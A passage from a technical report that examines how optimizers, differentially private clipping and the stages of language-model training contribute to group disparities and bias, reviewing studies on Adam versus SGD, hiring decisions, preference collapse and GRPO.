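| Age: demographic parity | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

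The adaptive rules scored higher on every measure. The largest difference is in demographic parity by gender. That measure is also the hardest to interpret, because even a perfect classifier would score below 100% if men and women in the photographs smile at different rates. The momentum figures come from a separate experiment with less tuning, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

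Across the three datasets and four architectures, Adam matched or beat SGD in nearly every comparison. With the vision transformer, the largest advantage over SGD in equalised odds was 9 points, which RMSProp achieved on FairFace when groups were defined by race. On MS-COCO, RMSProp and SGD both scored zero for equalised odds, apparently because the networks never recognised some rare objects.

A further test on CelebA supports the idea that the division by √v is responsible. AdaBound, a version of Adam that limits this division to behave more like SGD, scored almost the same as SGD with momentum. AdamW, which keeps the full division, scored about as well as Adam.

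To check whether the difference was due to chance, Kolahdouzi and colleagues trained the vision transformer on CelebA ten times with each rule and compared the runs in pairs. In eight of twelve comparisons the p-value was 0.001, the lowest that a one-sided test of this kind can give with ten pairs, so the adaptive rule must have scored higher in all ten. The other four p-values were at most 0.007. The random seed therefore doesn't explain the difference. But repetition can't rule out poor tuning, since a badly chosen step size would affect every SGD run.

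SGD may also have learned some tasks less well. On CelebA, all three rules reached 91% to 92% accuracy. On FairFace, where the fairness differences were often larger, SGD reached 89.4% and Adam 92.2% with the vision transformer, while with a ResNet-18 SGD reached 86.2% and Adam 90.3%. Under-optimisation could explain part of SGD's fairness disadvantage on FairFace. Kolahdouzi and colleagues reply that on CelebA, SGD was still less fair than RMSProp despite a slightly higher F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

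They also removed men from CelebA at random, reducing their share of the photographs from 42% to 22% and then to 2%, and trained with RMSProp and SGD five times at each level. The two rules' scores for demographic parity and equalised odds differed most at 2% and least at 42%. So the update rule's effect depends on the data and is largest where the data are most unbalanced.

The differences were much smaller on two tables of personal records. In the census data, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 12.2 points with Adam and 12.4 with SGD. When Kolahdouzi and colleagues added a fairness penalty to the loss, the gap fell to 7.0 with Adam but only to 11.8 with SGD. Adaptive rules may therefore help most when the objective already penalizes unequal treatment.

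### What their theorem about scatter shows

Kolahdouzi and colleagues explain their results partly with a theorem about a model with one parameter, w. One group's loss is ½(w − 1)² and the other's is ½(w + 1)². The groups are equally large in the population, so w = 0 minimizes the average population loss. The researchers treat this as the fair point because the groups' losses are equal there. But the training sample is unbalanced, with a share p₀ from the first group and p₁ from the second. Each update uses one random example.

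With a constant step size, w never settles, because each example pulls it towards 1 or −1. Kolahdouzi and colleagues approximate the training process by a continuous random motion and find that the final values follow a normal distribution. For both rules its centre is p₀ − p₁, which is the minimum of the loss on the unbalanced sample. The variances differ:

- SGD: 4ηp₀p₁
- RMSProp: 2η√(p₀p₁)

RMSProp's variance is larger unless the sample is balanced. The table shows the results of these formulas for a step size of 0.1 and a sample with 10% from the first group.

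| | SGD | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the final values | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Runs within 0.2 of the fair point | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Runs below −1 | 15% | 21% |

As in the theorem, more RMSProp runs end near the fair point, but only because their endpoints are more spread out. This spread also puts more of them below −1, where the disparity and both groups' losses are larger than at −1. The difference between the groups' losses is 2|w|, which averages about 1.6 under either rule. RMSProp therefore makes an unusually fair run more likely without making the typical run fairer.

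In their simulation of this case, about 10% of RMSProp runs ended within 0.2 of the fair point, while SGD runs rarely did. The difference is in the direction given by the theorem, but 10% is far above the formula's 0.7%, so the approximation leaves out something important about training with steps of this size.

The theorem also doesn't isolate the update rule from the step size. Raising SGD's step size from 0.1 to about 0.167 would give it the same variance as RMSProp. In a perfectly balanced sample, both rules would be centred on the fair point and, by the formulas, equally scattered. When the imbalance is slight, the formulas imply that more SGD runs end near the fair point, because they scatter less around a centre that is already almost fair.

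The theorem also does not explain the experiments. It predicts the same average with more variation, but the ten repeated runs on CelebA showed a consistent difference.

Two further theorems show that, in a single step, RMSProp has smaller upper bounds than SGD on how far the groups' updates can differ and on how much demographic parity can worsen. The proofs assume gradients large enough that dividing by √v shrinks every update. A smaller step size would shrink SGD's updates too, and a smaller upper bound does not mean that RMSProp does better in the usual case.

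### A benchmark with mixed results

Tan and colleagues, who compared separate and shared classifiers, also varied the optimiser. The table gives the gap in accuracy between groups (AUC for the two skin tasks) in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs. AdamW is a variant of Adam that handles regularisation differently.

| What the model predicts | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
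| Wavy hair (CelebA) | 6.8 ± 0.3 | 7.9 ± 0.3 | 7.7 ± 0.1 |
| Gender (UTKFace) | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 2.3 ± 0.6 | 2.7 ± 0.7 |
| Ethnicity (FairFace) | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Whether the face is visible (Facet) | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 4.2 ± 0.9 | 6.8 ± 1.1 |
| Malignancy (HAM10000) | 4.1 ± 2.1 | 4.5 ± 1.7 | 3.4 ± 1.1 |
| Malignancy (Fitz17k) | 2.9 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | 3.6 ± 1.8 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 1.7 ± 0.9 |

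SGD had a clearly smaller gap on CelebA, the dataset on which Kolahdouzi and colleagues found the opposite. Tan and colleagues contrast this with Fitz17k, where Adam did better, but the difference there is 0.6 points, less than the variation between SGD runs. FairFace is a better example of an advantage for Adam. Adam and AdamW are both adaptive but differ by 2.6 points on Facet, so knowing that an optimizer is adaptive is not enough to predict the result.

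Tan and colleagues compared how much results varied across optimisers, batch sizes and network depths, and found that the optimiser produced the most variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. For the accuracy gap on CelebA, the standard deviation was 0.43 points across optimisers, 0.18 across network depths and 0.09 across batch sizes. These figures include random variation between runs, which on Fitz17k was about as large as the differences between optimisers.

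The two studies tuned their models differently.

| | Kolahdouzi and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task on CelebA | Happy expression | Wavy hair |
| Momentum in SGD | None in the main comparison | 0.9 |
| Step sizes tried for SGD | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Step sizes tried for Adam | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Reduction of the step size | Halved after 5 passes without improvement | For SGD, divided by 10 every 30 passes |
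| Batch size | 64, except where tuned | 256 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 60 | 100 |
| Regularisation (weight decay) | Fixed | Tuned |

Although the stated ranges of step sizes for SGD differ, the effective upper limit is about 0.1 in both studies, because a momentum of 0.9 makes SGD move about ten times as far when the slope is steady. Tan and colleagues also chose among trained models partly by how well they performed on each group, and they describe a schedule of step-size reductions only for SGD. Both choices could have helped SGD.

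Momentum alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kolahdouzi and colleagues found that SGD with momentum still did worse than Adam. The task and the measure may explain more of it. On CelebA, Tan and colleagues found almost identical demographic parity with SGD and Adam (67.20 and 67.22), and the difference in equalised odds was smaller than the variation between Adam runs. The clear difference they found was in accuracy, which Kolahdouzi and colleagues did not compare between groups.

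Together, the two studies are good evidence that changing the optimiser, and tuning the step size to suit it, can change a disparity while the data, objective and architecture stay the same. They do not support a general rule that Adam is fairer than SGD. Adam had the smaller average gap in five of the benchmark's seven tasks, but in several of those five the difference could easily be due to chance.

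### Why gradient descent learns rare classes slowly

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer mechanism for Adam's large advantage on text. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment, so each possible word is a class. A few words are very common, and most are rare.

Suppose each word has its own parameter, which starts at a distance of 1 from its best value. The loss for each word is half the squared distance, and the average loss weights each word by its frequency π. With a step size of 1, gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1 − π at each step. For a word with a frequency of 50%, the distance falls to 0.1% of its original value in ten steps. For a word with a frequency of 0.1%, it falls only to 99% in ten steps and takes 693 steps to halve.

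A larger step size would speed up learning for the rare word, but too large a step would make the common word's parameter overshoot and become unstable. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, avoids this problem. With a step of 0.05, both parameters reach their targets in 20 steps.

Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier in which all examples of a class are identical and no two classes share an input. In the limit of very small steps, the loss for a class with frequency π falls roughly as 1/(πt) under gradient descent, where t is the training time, so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on class frequency.

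They found the same pattern in real networks. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and divided the words into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. With Adam, the model improved on every group, but with SGD it made little or no progress on the rarest words.

Rare classes can also produce a gap between gradient descent and Adam on images. Kunstner and colleagues built a set of handwritten digits in which half of the images came from 10 common classes and half from about 10,000 rare classes with five images each, which they created by adding barcodes to existing images. Gradient descent learned the common half and made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both. On a subset of ImageNet with equally common classes, SGD and Adam performed about equally well, but a gap appeared when the class frequencies resembled those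 of words.

The random selection of examples did not cause the gap either, since the gap also appeared when every update used all the data. Sign descent did about as well as Adam, which suggests that the direction of the update matters more than momentum or overall step length. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. An engineer can therefore reduce the problem by changing either the objective or the update rule.

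These results mostly concern the loss on the training data. A model that fits a rare class may still predict poorly on new cases, since it may have memorised the few examples available. However, Kunstner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-2 on new text.

The slow learning is often temporary. Milligan (2025), in *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, reports that gradient descent reduces the loss for all classes if training continues long enough. The disparity is therefore due to under-optimisation, but it may last for the whole of a realistic training run.

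A small group of people differs from a rare class, and the mechanism applies most directly when the group depends on its own parameters, such as those for names or dialect words that other people seldom use. If all groups share the same parameters, as in the one-parameter model, Adam has no separate step size to raise for the minority. Milligan also reports that rotating the parameter space, so that each new parameter mixes several old ones, can improve or ruin Adam's performance. Rotation does not affect the performance of gradient descent.

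### Muon and rarely mentioned facts

Muon is a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It breaks the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, and sets every strength to 1. In symbols, it replaces the gradient G = USVᵀ with UVᵀ, where S holds the strengths. In practice, it applies a faster approximation of this step to an average of recent gradients.

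In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps a language model learn rare facts. They trained a small model to answer questions about details such as the birthdays and employers of more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached almost perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the others, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned fastest and varied least between runs.

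A two-by-two matrix shows how Adam can fail where Muon does not. Suppose the gradient has strength 0.9 for a common fact and 0.1 for a rare one.

If each fact has its own input, the gradient has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Sign descent and Muon both change the diagonal entries to 1, so they learn the two facts equally fast. But suppose the common fact uses the sum of the two inputs, (1, 1), and the rare fact uses their difference, (1, −1). The gradient then has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0.4 in the other two. Sign descent changes all four entries to 1, which has no effect on the rare fact. Muon still produces 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it still learns both facts equally fast.

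Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single step, with a very large number of facts in two frequency classes. When the best-learned fact has a probability close to 1, Muon gives the worst-learned fact almost the same probability. Under gradient descent, the worst-learned fact's probability approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Sign descent can give results as balanced as Muon's or a large disparity, depending on how the model represents the facts.

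The proof assumes that the representations of different facts are perpendicular and that the optimisers keep no running averages. In the simulations, the disparity between facts grew and then shrank as the loss fell, under every optimiser. A comparison made halfway through training can therefore exaggerate a difference that would later disappear. The invented people differed only in how often they appeared, so the experiment does not show that Muon reduces disparities between demographic groups.

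### Private training and the cap on each example

The standard method of differentially private training is DP-SGD. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen cap, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to the cap. Without the cap, one unusual person's data could change the model too much for the noise to hide.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported that differentially private training lowered accuracy more for classes and groups with few examples. In gender classification, it widened the existing accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned faces. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis.

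The one-parameter model shows how the cap can cause this. A cap of 2 on each example's gradient moved the balance from c = 1 to 0.11, and a cap of 1 moves it further. At c = 1, the capped average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so gradient descent lowers c. Once c falls below 0.5, group A's gradients of 2c are within the cap, while group B's are still −1. The average is zero when

0.9 × 2c − 0.1 × 1 = 0

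which gives c = 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056. Group B's squared error rises from 81 to about 98.9, and group A's falls from 1 to about 0.003.

For any cap K up to 18, the same calculation gives c = K/18. A cap of 18 does not change the final result, and as the cap approaches zero, c approaches 0, the majority's value.

In this model, noise adds the same amount on average to both groups' squared errors, but it can hurt a small group more if each group has its own prediction. The cap then only delays group B, because group B's gradients shrink as its prediction approaches 10. Noise of the same size still disturbs both predictions, and the average loss pulls group B's back only a ninth as strongly. With small steps, group B's prediction therefore has about nine times the variance of group A's.

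Later research separated these causes. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Lens of Fairness* (2021), Tran, Dinh and Fioretto connected the cap's effect on a group to the size of the group's gradients, and the noise's effect to how sharply the group's loss curves. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2023), Esipova and colleagues argued that the main problem is the cap's effect on the direction of the average gradient.

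Esipova and colleagues proposed multiplying all the gradients by the same factor where possible, instead of shrinking only the large ones. In the A/B example, no gradient exceeds 20 while c is between 0 and 10, so dividing them all by 20 satisfies a cap of 1 and leaves the balance at c = 1. However, this shrinks the useful part of the update relative to the noise. In 2021, Xu, Du and Wu had proposed adjusting the cap for each group, which requires group labels.

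### Whether clipping is just a different loss

A defender of the view that the training algorithm adds no bias can reply that clipping changes the objective. In the A/B example this is correct. Let r be the difference between the prediction and the true value. Capping the gradient of r² at 1 has the same effect as ordinary gradient descent on this loss:

- r², if r is between −½ and ½
- |r| − ¼, otherwise

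This is a version of the Huber loss, which statisticians use to reduce the influence of outliers, in this case the examples in group B. On this account, the engineer chose a loss that gives less weight to large errors, and the algorithm minimised it.

The same translation works for any linear model with a single output, although the point at which the loss changes shape then varies with the size of each example's inputs. It generally fails for networks with more than one layer. Consider a very small network whose output is the product of two parameters, u and v. For an example whose gradient exceeds the cap of 1, the capped gradient is, apart from its sign,

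(v, u) / √(u² + v²)

If these were the slopes of some loss, the first would change with v at the same rate as the second changes with u. The two rates are u²/(u² + v²)^1.5 and v²/(u² + v²)^1.5, which are about 0.09 and 0.36 when u = 1 and v = 2. No loss has these slopes, so the update rule cannot be equivalent to gradient descent on a different objective.

Even for linear models, the reply succeeds only by redefining the objective as whatever the procedure minimises. The claim that the training algorithm causes no bias would then be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The distinction also matters when inspecting a system, because an auditor who checks only the data, the loss formula and the model would miss the cap and could not explain why group B's error rose from 81 to 98.9.

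## Which stage of language-model training produces bias

A language model usually goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of text. All later stages are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers may also train the model with automatic rewards, for example from a program that checks answers to maths problems.

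Each stage has its own data, objective and training algorithm, while the architecture usually stays the same. Tracing a bias to pretraining therefore shows when it arose, but not whether the data, objective, architecture or training algorithm produced it.

### Hiring decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. A second experiment, with 13 of the models, compared men and women. The table shows the gaps for seven of the models, in percentage points.

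| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the pairs that tested race. In the rest, it accepted only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap in the table. Every later model either favoured Black applicants or had a gap too small to distinguish from zero (as with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini). In the gender experiment, ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and the other two showed no clear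 gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods first overcorrected a bias from the pretraining text and then moved closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation. Only one of their models dates from 2023, and models released years apart differ in much more than their post-training.

Which group a model favours also depends on what it is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each applicant's salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which gave women more interviews in the other experiment, estimated $899 more for men when it acted as an ordinary recruiter.

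Part of this gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

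### Following one model through its stages

Across six models and three tasks, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 race or ethnicity biases, all favouring minorities. One clean test of whether post-training causes these biases would be to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version.

The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of its open model OLMo 3 from each stage of training, which allows a comparison of this kind. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four copies write short stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the person's gender. Another model read each story and labelled the person as male or female. The table compares the odds that the person was labelled female with the same odds for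 the base model's stories. The last column shows what these odds would mean for an occupation in which half the people in the base model's stories were women.

| Copy taken after | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women, if the base model chose 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
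| Automatic rewards | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning, and the later increases are small compared with the uncertainty. Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts. The base model could not follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person story to continue, while the other copies received a request for a story.

Post-training did not remove the base model's occupational stereotypes. The model was still least likely to choose women as carpenters and mechanics, and most likely to choose them as secretaries and nurses. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, it chose women at a higher rate than their share of the US workforce.

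Gadhia and colleagues searched the roughly 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for an explanation of the shift towards women. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither count explains the shift. The data could still be the cause, because word counts are a crude measure of what a model can learn. For instance, a modest number of stories with female heroes could affect the model's own stories without changing the totals much.

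They also found that the model wrote differently about men and women when the prompt did state the gender. Post-training made stories about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after fine-tuning, with no clear increase over the base model after the later stages.

### When stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 copies of language models saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype, so 50% means no overall preference.

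In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The score then changed little through the rest of pretraining and post-training. The model tended to prefer a stereotype if the group and the stereotypical word often appeared together in the pretraining text. This correlation was absent at the start and clear by step 2,000.

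Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training had changed how models produce stereotypes internally. They added noise to a model's representation of a group's name, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the model's internal values one location at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. The locations that restored the most were nearly the same before and after post-training. Restoring a base model with values from its post-trained version worked about as well as using its own values, and so did restoring the post-trained model with values from the base model.

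They also varied the random seed and the pretraining text separately. Ten models that differed only in their random seed had similar overall scores, with a standard deviation of about one point, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points. Another 25 models differed only in their pretraining text. Removing Reddit posts moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both of the study's tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. A model trained on a mixture of two text collections scored 63.5% on one test, higher than models trained on either collection alone, which scored 61.0% and 61.9%.

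All these texts came from similar sources, so the small differences between recipes do not mean that data are unimportant. Training on text without the stereotypes would be a much stronger test. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters, and a model's preference between two sentences may not predict a hiring decision. Even so, the bias appeared early and matched the text, which is good evidence that ordinary stereotypes come mainly from pretraining data.

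### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A more direct way to compare the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning is to swap the fine-tuning data between two models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of cognitive biases. One such bias is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent.

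The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of fine-tuning examples, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model is normally fine-tuned on only one of these sets, but the experiment fine-tuned both models on both, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. It then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models that share fine-tuning examples should have similar biases if the biases come from fine-tuning, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

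The models' biases grouped more strongly by pretraining than by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, where values near 0 mean a poor fit and 1 is the maximum. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. When the researchers compared individual test scenarios instead of average bias scores, fine-tuning data also had a detectable effect, but it was smaller than that of pretraining (0.034 against 0.066).

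Some biases were also strong with one seed and nearly absent with another. Scores averaged over seeds correlated with the original models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Pretraining was the strongest of the three influences, but its silhouette score was still low, at 0.104. That score doesn't separate the effects of pretraining data, pretraining procedure and architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers, so the result is less likely to depend on one unusual pair of models.

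These results concern cognitive biases rather than group disparities, so they do not show where a hiring gap between men and women would come from. Only a few of the 32 tests cover social judgements such as stereotyping.

### Political opinions

Political opinions may depend more on fine-tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two datasets and tracked their answers on topics such as immigration and abortion. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, 67% supported the position in question. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of fine-tuning. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive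 answer by 15 points.

This does not contradict the evidence for pretraining, since Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, and fine-tuning can shift opinions that pretraining has already shaped. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that left-leaning content was over-represented in the training data of open models. It also found that the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances, and that this was already true of most base models.

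Bhatia and colleagues also compared three methods of preference training:

- PPO first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.
- DPO learns directly from the pairs of answers, but still uses the fine-tuned model as a reference.
- SimPO drops the reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

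The table shows how much each method changed the probability of a supportive answer about immigration, in percentage points. In most pairs in the ordinary dataset, the two answers took similar political stances. In every pair in the artificial dataset, the preferred answer supported the position and the rejected answer opposed it.

| Method | Ordinary preference data | Artificial preference data |
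|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

The methods produced very different opinions from the same artificial data. DPO had by far the largest effect with those data but the smallest with the ordinary data, so a method's effect depends on the data.

The three methods have different loss functions, so much of the difference between them comes from the objective and is not proof that the training algorithm causes bias. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same best solution if the reward and the penalty are the same, so a difference between those two could come from the way each one approaches that solution. The experiment does not show whether it does, because PPO also depends on a separate reward model, and weakening PPO's penalty made PPO's effect larger.

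A stage can also have different effects depending on its data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options through two versions of OLMo 3. The preference appeared during DPO in the version whose DPO data compared chat responses, but it did not appear in the version whose DPO data compared the quality of reasoning.

### Preference collapse

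Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, even if the data represent everyone's preferences correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied the usual objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it was before preference training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best solution is

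π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π is the trained model's probability of giving the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that people prefer tea is

exp(r_tea) / (exp(r_tea) + exp(r_coffee))

so exp(r_tea − r_coffee) must equal 60/40, or 1.5. The trained model's odds of recommending tea are then

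(reference model's odds) × 1.5^(1/β)

If the reference model recommends each drink half the time, its odds of recommending tea are 1. With β = 1, the trained model's odds are 1.5, and it recommends tea 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and it recommends tea about 98% of the time. The table also includes two reference models that favor one drink.

| Reference model recommends tea | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.1 |
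|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

The reward is accurate in every case, but only an even reference with β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. Xiao and colleagues focus on the reference model's influence. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the reference model gives one answer almost no probability and the trained model virtually ignores the people who prefer it. In their tests with Llama-2-7B, the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two answers generated for the same prompt.

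They call this "algorithmic bias", but in this report's terms it comes from the objective. The formula describes the best possible solution, so any training algorithm that reaches it will produce the same imbalance. They acknowledge that stopping early can reduce the problem, because the model then remains further from that solution. In the small example with groups A and B, however, stopping early could make the minority's error much larger.

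Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which makes the best solution proportional to exp(r) alone. The first version made one small model produce nonsense, because it also encouraged the huge number of meaningless answers. A second version applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. This version reduced a measure of the mismatch between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

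The experiments did not compare demographic groups, but if most of the people who preferred coffee belonged to one group, a model trained with β = 0.1 would seldom give that group the answer it wanted.

### Update rules in reinforcement learning

Two findings from reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, show that the update rule can shape a model's behaviour, but neither shows harm to a group of people.

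One concerns GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason. For each question, the model writes several answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes the tokens in an answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO divides the advantage by the answer's length. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token in a 100-token wrong answer gets a push of −0.01, but each token in a 1,000-token one gets only −0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this encourages long wrong answers. It also favours short answers among the correct ones.

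Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each question gets. If four of the eight answers to a question are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one of the eight answers to another question is correct, it is about 0.33, so the rewards for that harder question get about 1.5 times the weight.

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and trained a small Qwen2.5 model on maths problems. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped improving. The corrected method prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers were longer than correct ones in a Qwen3 model trained with GRPO. This is weaker evidence about the cause, since hard questions may lead to answers that are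 both longer and more often wrong.

The division by length is part of GRPO's published formula, so one could say that GRPO has a different objective. The same can't be said of PPO, whose formula contains no such division. Liu and colleagues still found one in all five of the popular open-source PPO programs they checked. Anyone who used these programs was training on something other than the stated objective, probably without knowing it.

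*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier reports that Qwen-Math models improved greatly on a maths test after training with random rewards. Random rewards should teach a model nothing, because they push each token's probability up and down equally often. Shao and colleagues (2025) attributed the gains to clipping, which in PPO and GRPO limits how much a token's probability can rise in one round of updates. In private training, clipping limits gradients instead.

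If clipping limits the increase in a token's probability to 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, after which further upward pushes have no effect but downward ones still do. A token at 50% can rise to 60%, and one at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random rewards may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

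If the model already tends to reason correctly, this could raise its score. Qwen-Math models are unusual in this respect. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the problems in one test when given only the question, but 50.6% when the question was in Qwen's standard template. Some of the apparent gain from training could therefore come from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Later studies of random rewards had conflicting results, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* treats it as an open question whether clipping provides a useful learning signal at all.

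## How to find which part is responsible

The most direct way to test whether one part of the pipeline contributes to a disparity is to change only that part and train again. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer of the health-care software did this with the target, and the disparity fell by 84%. However, random variation between runs can hide a real effect, and it isn't always clear what counts as changing only one part.

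### Changing one part at a time

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether Adam produces a smaller accuracy gap between two groups than SGD does. She trains the model with each optimizer on the same data, using five random seeds, and gets these gaps in percentage points.

| Seed | Gap with SGD | Gap with Adam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
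| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

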